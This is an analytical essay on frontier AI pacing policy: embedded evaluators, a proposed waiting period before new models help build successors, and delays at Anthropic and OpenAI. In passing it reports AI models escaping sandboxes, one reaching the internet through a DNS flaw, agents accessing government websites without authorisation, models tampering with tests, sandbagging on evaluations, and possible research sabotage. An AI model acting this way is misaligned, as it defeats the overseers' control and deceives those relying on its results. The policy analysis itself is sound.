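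Cotra thought METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack had got "pretty far", because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment falls far short of that standard. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions that protect intellectual property or security, which may well cover much of what Anthropic removed, but it wants a time limit on the process. The field moves so quickly that a company could probably release much of the withheld evidence within a year or so without helping a competitor.

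### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

The open letter appeared on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Its signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set as one of their minimum conditions that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Anthropic's first choice of evaluator did not meet this condition. As a large customer, Accenture has some reason to want the truth about Claude. But it also earns money by helping other organisations adopt AI, and a damning report on Claude would be unlikely to help that business.

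Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic's ability to stop paying Accenture may be a worse problem than the source of the money. National banks in the United States fund their own federal regulator through fees, and that system is workable because a bank cannot withhold its fee when it dislikes a finding.

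The worry about METR, a nonprofit that raises donations, is more about personal ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside by that standard. Anthropic wants evaluators who are both independent and expert in how tests of frontier models go wrong, but many people with that expertise know the people who build the models.

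METR's record counts in its favour, since friendship has evidently not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The October review was also unflattering, although Anthropic could have blocked it. It is impossible to know whether a team of strangers would have been harsher.

Gyges's complaint about staffing is harder to answer, because six people cannot follow everything that happens in a frontier AI company. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or access, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

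Anthropic can also end the arrangement. Doing so after a harsh report would embarrass a newly listed company, which gives METR some protection. But narrowing METR's access slightly, or giving more of the work to a more lenient evaluator, would attract much less attention.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, whom a company can dismiss more easily than it can dismiss METR. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

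The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety within the company.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something that company policy forbids. Either way, the case is bad for embedded evaluation, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR are likely to be more guarded with it, even about matters they are free to discuss. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions include candid one-to-one conversations with staff and protection from retaliation for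 evaluators but not for the staff who speak to them, which looks like an oversight. A written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator, settled before the evaluator arrives, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

### From a promise to a legal duty

The law that Amodei proposed in November would make Anthropic's promise a legal requirement for every frontier company. Each would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not "a complete solution" because one careless company can endanger the public however well the others behave. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies had already pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but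 they can abandon that pledge.

A statute would address the biggest weakness of the present arrangement, which is that a company can stop hosting evaluators when it dislikes their reports. It would not automatically settle who selects and pays them. If companies keep the choice, they can choose lenient evaluators, and evaluators who want the next contract have a reason to be lenient. Amodei's second principle, under which government would license the outside organisations that test models, suggests a remedy. Congress could extend the same licences to embedded evaluators and fund their work with a compulsory levy on the companies.

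The law could also attach consequences to what evaluators find. Under the second principle, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If embedded evaluators reported to the agency with that power, they would be much more like bank supervisors than METR's team is now. Congress would then have to keep them from adopting bank supervisors' confidentiality too, or the public could learn less from legally required evaluations than it has from METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic.

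## The waiting period before a new model may help build its successor

The speed limit on RSI is the newest part of the November essay. In September, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of unchecked progress but named no period. In November, he proposed that a company that trains a significantly better frontier model be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Parekh thinks this is the first time the head of a frontier company has asked for a government speed limit aimed at RSI.

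Others had already worked on the idea. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes an option that would let companies do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. On 11 November, annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposed a wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. This proposal usefully complements Amodei's because it addresses several ways a company might get around a wait.

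Amodei thinks many of the ways AI companies already use models in their research are unremarkable, but that full RSI would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. He wants "a principled way to draw a line" between the two.

Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to prevent full RSI, but on its own it would only limit how fast full RSI could run. It restricts how soon a model can be used for research, but not how much of the research AI may do. A company could hand all its research to AI, with nobody following the work, as long as each model had served its wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei giving a more fitting description of the wait, as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons. Operators can also insert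 the rods fully to shut the reactor down, but a wait of fixed length could not stop the automation loop.

### Sixty to ninety days by law, fourteen at Anthropic

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of its own, without a law requiring it.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Which models must wait | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier |
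| Length | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Start of the clock | End of training, as Gould and Bostock understand it | End of training |
| Barred use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models |
| Safety and security work | Outside the ban, which concerns only capabilities | Permitted |
| Change of length | A qualified agency may increase it substantially | Anthropic may lengthen it |

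Under either version, the company can continue its research with the previous model, and the ban does not cover ordinary sales of the new one.

Apart from its length, Anthropic's promise is stricter than the law in one way, because it covers every model that advances the frontier, whereas a modest advance might not count as "significantly greater" under the law. But the law would ban more uses. It would cover anything that makes future frontier models more capable, which seems to include having the new model write training data for the next one. Anthropic promises only not to use the model for research with that aim, and a company could argue that producing data is not research. There is no sign that Anthropic intends to argue this, but a less careful company might, so Congress would do well to keep the broader wording.

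The legal and voluntary waiting periods differ most in who controls their length. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the legal one. Anthropic sets its own, which is now 14 days and which Amodei expects may grow. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. So Anthropic could also drop the wait. Constantin points out that Anthropic announced the experiment only weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

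### What one wait costs

An example with invented numbers shows how a wait slows a company down. Suppose the research for the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work go twice as fast. A company that uses the new model at once finishes in 90 days. A company that has to wait 60 days does 60 days' worth of the work with the old model, then does the remaining 120 days' worth in 60 days with the new one. It finishes after 120 days, 30 days later than it would have without the wait.

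In general, suppose the research would take *W* days at the old model's speed, the new model works *g* times as fast, and the wait lasts *d* days, with *d* no greater than *W*. The research takes *W*/*g* days without a wait and *d* + (*W* − *d*)/*g* days with one, so the wait adds *d*(1 − 1/*g*) days. This does not depend on *W*, so a wait delays a large project by the same number of days as a small one.

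| Speed with the new model | Days lost to a 14-day wait | Days lost to a 60-day wait | Days lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old | 2.8 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |
| Almost unlimited | 14 | 60 | 90 |

The speeds describe the whole research effort, including people and computing power, and they compare the new model with the previous one, not with having no AI. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled covers about a year and several models, so the speedup from one model to the next is probably well below a factor of 2 at present, and a fair guess is somewhere near the top row.

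A wait therefore slows AI development only a little now, but would slow it much more as models approach full RSI, when each one would be a far better researcher than the last. This is a good property for a speed limit, and it makes the measure easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will ever speed up research much. If they are right, the law will hardly slow anyone. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for its own nine-month rule.

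If research becomes so fast that the old model could finish the successor within the waiting period, *d* is greater than *W* and the formula no longer applies. The company then builds the successor without help from the newest model. The wait still limits how often one model can help build the next, to about 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, 6 times with 60 days and 4 times with 90. People might have some chance of keeping up with four generations a year, but twenty-six would be very fast, which is a reason not to treat Anthropic's 14 days as a small version of the same protection.

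The example also gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's choice of 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors who want new models, in a race where every company has to keep pace. That is plausible, since a company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't. But if a new model speeds up research by only a quarter, Anthropic could adopt the full 60 days and lose about 12 days per generation, and it has just accepted a six-week delay to pretraining. Either Anthropic expects its next models to speed up research by much more than a quarter, or it could accept a longer wait than it has promised.

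### How the delays add up

Losses build up over several generations of models, and forecasters have tried to estimate the total. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock used the same model.

| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
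|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
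| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delay is larger for later milestones because more waits come before them and because each wait causes a longer delay as models improve. The total delay is still smaller than the sum of the waits. Häggström calculated that sum for Anthropic's 14 days, using deliberately generous assumptions. He supposed that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the point where the company could no longer stop its AI, and that all progress would halt during each wait. This gives 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he found so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half his figure because companies keep working during a wait with the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind.

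The two sets of forecasts agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. He also assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he considers generous. Congress is very unlikely to pass anything by January, and if small upgrades were exempt from the wait, the real delay could be shorter.

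Gould and Bostock compare their result, a delay of 126 days, with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. It is about a third of one year. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait adds roughly two days of delay, and each day of a 14-day wait adds more, so returns seem to diminish as the wait gets longer. At two days of delay per day of waiting, a full year's delay would require a wait of about six months. The agency in Amodei's proposal could in principle require that, because he wants it to be able to raise the period "substantially". He also proposes capability thresholds, which could add further delay. Still, in the only published model that anyone has applied to the waiting period, the initial 60 to 90 days would provide only a fraction of the time he said he needed.

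### Whether the periods are too short

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks neither 14 days nor 60 to 90 days is enough to contain the risk. According to 凤凰网, he objects that Amodei clearly opposes full RSI but proposes policies that could still let the industry come dangerously close to it. His objection is correct for the waiting period, since a company that had automated nine tenths of its research could automate the rest without breaking the rule. Another part of the law, such as the government's power to block a model, would have to stop it.

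The Straits Times reports that Amodei responds to complaints about the length of the waiting period by saying that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. On this view, the wait adds time and also lets researchers examine a model before it has any part in building its successor. The AI Futures Project argues more specifically that a wait postpones the point at which the most capable model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals.

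The protection this offers depends on what researchers can find in two weeks. That is enough time to run a large set of automatic tests and notice a model that often cheats or deceives, but probably not enough for a thorough outside assessment. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about eleven weeks. Although that was a broader job than testing one model, it suggests that outsiders would more realistically need 60 to 90 days to reach a considered view. annawang adds that more capable models will have faults that take longer to bring out, such as those that appear only in long tasks, in models that keep a memory, or in swarms of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July. A 14-day wait is most likely to miss faults like these, which include the failures that alarmed Amodei most.

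The quality of the tests matters at least as much as the time available for them. If Mowshowitz is right about how inadequate even Anthropic's best safety practices are, a company could test conscientiously for the whole wait, find nothing, and put a misaligned model to work on day 15. A longer wait would then help only if the tests also improved.

Häggström's objection is partly moral. He notes that Amodei would like to see longer waits but will not adopt them without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He is among those who want companies to stop on their own and explain publicly why, a position abbreviated SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He says Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it that autumn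 against the essay *Against SURA*.

His principle is persuasive if one company's restraint delays the disaster. If a competitor causes it a few weeks later anyway, the company has given up its influence for very little. But this objection is much stronger against a complete stop than against a somewhat longer wait, which would delay Anthropic by only days or weeks per generation. Anthropic could accept a wait of 30 or 60 days without sharing Häggström's view of the odds.

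Lifland is more welcoming. He calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and likes that Anthropic will get some practice at pacing. The practice matters because nobody has run a frontier company under such a rule. The trial should show which uses are hard to classify and how often staff ask for exceptions, before Congress has to write definitions. But Lifland recommends that the law require a longer period, and he doesn't think any domestic measure will be enough. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, which would require an agreement between the United States and China.

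### Which models have to wait

A law that applies to "significantly" more capable models needs a way to measure the difference. A general index like Anthropic's AECI could miss the models that matter most here. A company might train a model that is mediocre at law and medicine but excellent at designing training runs, and the model's average score would hardly rise. The AI Futures Project suggests a measure that focuses on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research.

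Companies would also have a reason to train their models to underperform on tests of AI research, a practice called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs of sandbagging.

Small upgrades are a simpler way around the rule, and a company might use them without intending to cheat. Suppose it improves its model ten times in a year, by 2% each time. No single upgrade looks significant, yet the last version is about 22% better than the original. If the law compares each version only with the previous one, none of them has to wait.

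annawang proposes comparing a new model with the last one that completed a full wait. Small gains then accumulate until they add up to a substantial difference, and the next version has to wait. A minimum level of capability would keep the rule from covering harmless models. If a developer claimed that a model fell outside the rule and later found that it didn't, the developer would pay a penalty. This is a good solution, and Congress could adopt it in a sentence or two. It doesn't remove the need to decide how large a substantial difference is, but it makes that decision much less important, because a company that stays just under the line gains only a little time.

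### Use before training ends

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period begins after training, but a frontier model can be useful well before then. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning may already be better at research than the previous finished model. A company could use such checkpoints for months before declaring the training complete, and so get much of the benefit before the 14 days begin. It could also declare the training complete early, wait 14 days, and then improve the model further.

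Both problems come from starting the waiting period at the end of training, which a company can define largely as it likes. annawang proposes starting it separately for each checkpoint. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files it with an auditor. The waiting period starts that day, and until it ends, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Any change to the weights would change the hash, so the developer cannot test one version and deploy another. The developer doesn't have to share the weights themselves, which avoids a new risk of theft.

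In this design, the developer may continue to train a checkpoint during its wait. annawang considered forbidding this but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would want to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, because each one would hold up their work. They would also keep inventing better methods while training was paused, and could then apply them all at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. Because training continues, the checkpoint that finishes its wait is always somewhat older than the company's best one. This seems an acceptable drawback for a rule that aims to keep untested models out of research.

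annawang also provides for emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a corrected one that could counter it, the auditor could release that one checkpoint early for that one purpose, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Anthropic's exemption for security work might cover the same case, but it leaves the judgment to the company.

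### Research that serves both safety and capability

The exemption for safety and security work is sensible. Staff have to run a new model to test it, and the newest model may also be the best tool for finding weaknesses in the company's defences. Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and fixing those issues does not make the next model more intelligent.

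Other safety research is much harder to separate from work on capability. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for cheating, such as by tampering with a test instead of fixing the bug. Using the new model to find and repair such flaws in the training tasks makes the next model more honest, but it also makes it a better programmer, because it now has to learn to fix the bug. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability in this way. It thinks regulators would find it very difficult to tell the two apart, because companies know far more about their own projects than regulators do.

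"We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" considers three ways to treat safety work during the waiting period. The law could exempt testing, safety research and monitoring if companies did not abuse the exemption. If they did, the law could drop it, which would be easy to enforce but would deny safety researchers the best model for two or three months. A compromise is to permit safety research only if the company publishes it, including the code. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of the research and share the results with every competitor.

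Publication is the cleverest of these options because nobody has to decide what counts as safety research. But companies would keep their production code and best methods out of any project they had to publish, so they might learn less from the safety work about the models they actually use. The AI Futures Project would therefore let them withhold some details with an auditor's approval. These arrangements would be excessive for a 14-day wait but could be worthwhile for a 90-day one, since three months without the newest model might matter a good deal to safety researchers.

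A company that cannot use its new model to generate training data might also get around the rule by buying the data from an outside customer that generated it with that model. The AI Futures Project noticed this problem while designing a different rule, a minimum share of computing power for outside customers, and proposed forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A waiting period would need similar bans, but only for data from models that are still waiting.

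### Who checks

Embedded evaluators could tell from a company's records whether researchers had used a model during its waiting period, but checking what they had used it for is much more work. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible "with some iteration". At a company where thousands of agents write code all day, a team of six could only inspect samples or rely on other AI models to sort through the records.

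A stricter rule, proposed by annawang, would let staff use a waiting model only for safety testing. This would be easier to check, because any use outside the testing programme would be a violation, and auditors would not have to judge whether a given piece of code made the next model more capable. Employees could not use the model for harmless tasks either, such as writing emails or repairing the payroll system. For a 14-day wait this would be a minor nuisance, so Anthropic could easily adopt the stricter rule in its own experiment.

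### Starting the clock at public release

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but wants to change when it begins. He would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) had proposed something similar a week earlier. Brinton calculated that from late February to late September, the best models available to most Anthropic employees were on average about 5 points ahead of the best public ones on Anthropic's capability index.

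Patel expects this gap to grow. As progress speeds up, the same delay between internal use and release will mean a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building misuse classifiers and making arrangements with cloud providers and lawyers. A company that believes it is close to superintelligence will have less and less reason to do this work. The most capable models would then exist only inside a few companies, where neither the public nor the government could see what they do. Requiring companies to release their models would let far more people look for faults and give society some warning of what is coming.

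Amodei anticipates the reply that some models are too dangerous to release. He answers that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build the next generation, which he considers the most dangerous use. He argues that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before recursive self-improvement.

That last claim goes too far. Much of the work before a release is meant to stop outsiders from getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A company's own researchers are not trying to build a weapon, and a classifier that recognises questions about pathogens will not detect a model that is sabotaging an experiment. A model could be well aligned and carefully monitored, and so reasonably safe for internal research, while still being too easy for a determined criminal to misuse. Patel's argument is stronger when a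 company holds a model back because it doubts the model's alignment or its own monitoring, since those doubts apply even more strongly to using the model for research.

Patel's amendment would restrict Anthropic much more than the 14-day wait does. The company could not use its newest models for capabilities research during its current pause in general releases or for 90 days afterwards. The amendment would also tempt a company in a hurry to release too soon, although Patel wants companies to take their time over safeguards. If the 90 days start only at release, each week spent on safeguards delays the company's own use of the model for this research by a week. Amodei's proposal for mandatory government testing before release would reduce that danger, so the amendment makes more sense as part of the whole law than as a rule for one company to adopt alone.

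## Delays to training and release at Anthropic

The 14-day wait restricts what Anthropic may do with a finished model. The company has also slowed its work at three other points. Amodei counts these slowdowns among its "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", the five principles he wants made law.

| What Anthropic delayed | Stated reason | Condition for going ahead | Not disclosed |
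|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Security and alignment fell short of a new, higher standard | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | What the standard requires |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Testing was unfinished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | None stated | Which model, for how long, and who could still use it |
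| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers | Which models, since when, and how good is good enough |

### The next model's pretraining

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of the first delay. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei adds that the company had not had a safety or security incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

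The security reason fits a delay before pretraining, since the weights need protection as soon as pretraining begins. The alignment reason is less obvious, because much alignment work comes later and developers could improve their methods while pretraining runs. Perhaps the best argument for waiting anyway is that it is easier to insist on better alignment before paying for an enormous training run, because a company that has already spent the money will be reluctant to leave the result unused.

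Anthropic has not said what the higher standard requires. A start in January would therefore tell outsiders only that the company considered itself ready.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's relations with AI safety advocates were already poor. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety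 had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Archimedes's question is a good one because a claim of delay depends on what would otherwise have happened. Computing records can show that pretraining began in January, but not that anyone had planned to begin in November. An evaluator would need a training schedule written before the decision, and METR's team at Anthropic could ask for one. Until someone checks, the main reasons to believe Amodei are that his claim is specific, many of his employees know whether it is true, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements. Amodei seems unlikely to have invented the delay. It is easier to imagine that the delay is real but sets Anthropic back less than it appears to.

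### Internal use of one frontier model

Amodei describes the second delay in one sentence. Johnson quotes him as writing that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The past tense suggests that the delay is over, though Amodei doesn't say so.

This was apparently a broader restriction than the 14-day wait, which bars only research on making future models more capable. It also came at a stage when a misaligned model can do unusual damage, because employees may give AI agents access to the company's code and computing clusters, which customers' agents never use. Companies typically monitor their agents with software, often another AI model, that reads records of the agents' actions and alerts people to anything suspicious. METR had concluded in October that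 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the company was working on a real weakness, whether or not METR's review prompted the work.

Of the three delays, this one responds most directly to the escapes of summer 2026. Anthropic has disclosed little about it. Even the number of days would help Congress compare the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal with the time one company needed for extra testing.

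### The pause in general releases

Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", in Amodei's words, and pushed back some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models require.

An example with invented numbers shows why that standard has to rise. Suppose that customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are attempts to get help with a serious attack. A classifier that catches 99% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will stop 99 attempts and block about 10,000 harmless requests. That may be acceptable when the model can't help an attacker much. But a determined attacker can rephrase a request many times. If each version has an independent 1% chance of slipping through, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 versions will, and with a more capable model that one success could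 do far more harm. Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would then block more harmless requests from paying customers. Catching more attacks without doing that requires a better classifier, which takes time to build.

Amodei names none of the models that Anthropic held back. The pause can't have stopped every launch that autumn, since the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 by 9 November. Either the pause began later, it did not cover this model, or Mythos 5.2 was itself one of the delayed launches. Amodei wrote that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which suggests that the work was unfinished and the pause still in force on 30 November. Constantin and Parekh both understood it that way. Amodei gives no end date. The word "general" may mean that Anthropic could still offer a new model to a small group of selected customers in the meantime.

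A pause in releases immediately costs a company revenue, so it is a more convincing sacrifice than many safety promises. But it does much less to slow the growth of capabilities, because Anthropic can go on using an unreleased model in its own research once the 14 days are over. The pause also widens the gap between what its employees and the public have, which worries Patel.

### People and security

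The staff moves may matter more than the six weeks. Nolan reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models for users). More than 100 others are now following them, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research.

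Each move slows capabilities work and adds to safety work. The people who move also bring useful knowledge, since someone who has designed reinforcement learning tasks knows how models learn to cheat on them, and someone from inference knows the systems that hold the classifiers and the weights. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, cites these moves as evidence that Anthropic is doing more than delaying.

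However, the more than 100 people who were still moving at the end of November will probably not help much by January. People who change fields need time to become productive, and they take up the time of the colleagues who train them, so the new arrivals can hardly transform Anthropic's security in six weeks. The benefit should come later, if they stay. The size of the shift is also hard to judge without knowing how many people remain on capabilities research or how much computing power the safety teams get. Computing power may be the more informative figure, because AI agents do a growing share of the work at Anthropic.

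Parekh lists restricted computing clusters for Anthropic's most sensitive models as a security measure. Fewer people and programs can reach the weights on a restricted cluster, which makes theft harder and can also help prevent a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere.

Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which is an impressive amount of work but little evidence of how safe the weights are now. An issue can be anything from outdated software that nobody could exploit to an open path into the cluster, and Amodei's total does not separate them. A high count could equally mean that Anthropic searched thoroughly or that its systems had been in poor condition. An outside team could provide much better evidence by trying to steal dummy weights and reporting how far it got.

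### What six weeks costs

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, Anthropic has given up about half of a typical lead over an American competitor. The delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the gap between American and Chinese companies, which he puts at 6 to 12 months. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, so six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did before October 2025.

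The six-week delay to pretraining will probably set back Anthropic's capabilities by less than six weeks, perhaps noticeably less. Amodei concedes in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the delay. Before a large pretraining run, researchers train many small models to choose the design, data mix and settings. Another six weeks of such experiments should improve these choices, so the January run may produce a better model than the November run would have, or an equally good one sooner. Reinforcement learning on existing models can also continue.

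A six-week delay is also much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. Even if every delay slowed Anthropic by the full six weeks, the company would need nearly nine of them to gain one year.

Why accept this much delay, but not a complete stop? RogerDearnaley offers some rough numbers. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and only 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. The same numbers can be used to assess a shorter delay. Let *s* be the amount by which the delay improves Anthropic's own odds, and *p* the chance that it costs Anthropic the lead. The delay is worthwhile if

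(1 − *p*)(0.8 + *s*) + 0.6*p* > 0.8,

which simplifies to (1 − *p*)*s* > 0.2*p*. If a six-week delay has a 10% chance of costing Anthropic the lead, it has to improve the company's odds by a little over 2 percentage points. That seems achievable. If a longer delay has a 50% chance of doing so, it has to improve them by more than 20 points, which is impossible because they were 80% to begin with.

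This calculation depends on the gap between 80% and 60%. Someone who agrees with the Center for AI Safety's coalition would see little or no gap, and would conclude that Anthropic should accept any delay, however long, that makes its own models safer. So people often disagree about whether six weeks is generous or inadequate because they disagree about whether the world is better off with Anthropic in the lead. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's example persuades competitors to slow down, which would make delays more attractive.

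### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. Investors had paid $83 in the initial public offering, and the price had dipped below that during the previous week.

This is decent evidence that investors did not, on balance, expect the morning's news to hurt profits. It doesn't show that the delay itself cost nothing, because Amodei announced it together with a proposal for a law that would also slow his competitors, which might be worth more to shareholders than six weeks of pretraining. Some investors may also have concluded that a company willing to wait must be comfortably ahead.

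Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend and could also have moved the price. Nolan noted that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown. Anthropic and OpenAI later acknowledged in their December 2026 "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" that they had found weaknesses, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

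Economists usually judge an announcement's effect by comparing the share's movement with its normal daily swings. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to establish a normal range, and had already risen about 10% from the previous week's low for reasons unrelated to the essay. The share price also reflects only what a delay costs shareholders, so it cannot show whether Anthropic lost influence over the industry, the loss that matters most to Amodei's argument for staying in front.

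The reaction slightly weakens one excuse for short delays. The Straits Times attributed the shortness of Anthropic's 14-day wait to investor pressure, yet those investors reacted calmly to a delay three times as long. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives Anthropic some reason to try even longer delays.

### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI had slowed down more than once before Anthropic did. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

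OpenAI's September delay followed another escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) traces this to a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

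Radar Digital dates OpenAI's restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. That pause was about a quarter as long as the delay Anthropic plans, and it came at a different stage. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks after the pause ended if Radar Digital's date is right.

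Anthropic deserves some credit for acting before an incident forced it to. A company that slows down only after a model escapes is relying on the first escape to be harmless, which gets riskier as models become more capable. But "proactive" describes this delay better than the period around it, since Anthropic's models had been among those that escaped that summer.

OpenAI's pause had one advantage over Anthropic's in that outsiders could see what had gone wrong and what the company had changed. After a model reached the internet, OpenAI cut off internet access. An evaluator can check that fix, though it may well be too narrow, since a misaligned model can do harm without a connection. For Anthropic's pause, nobody outside the company can say what would count as enough progress by January.

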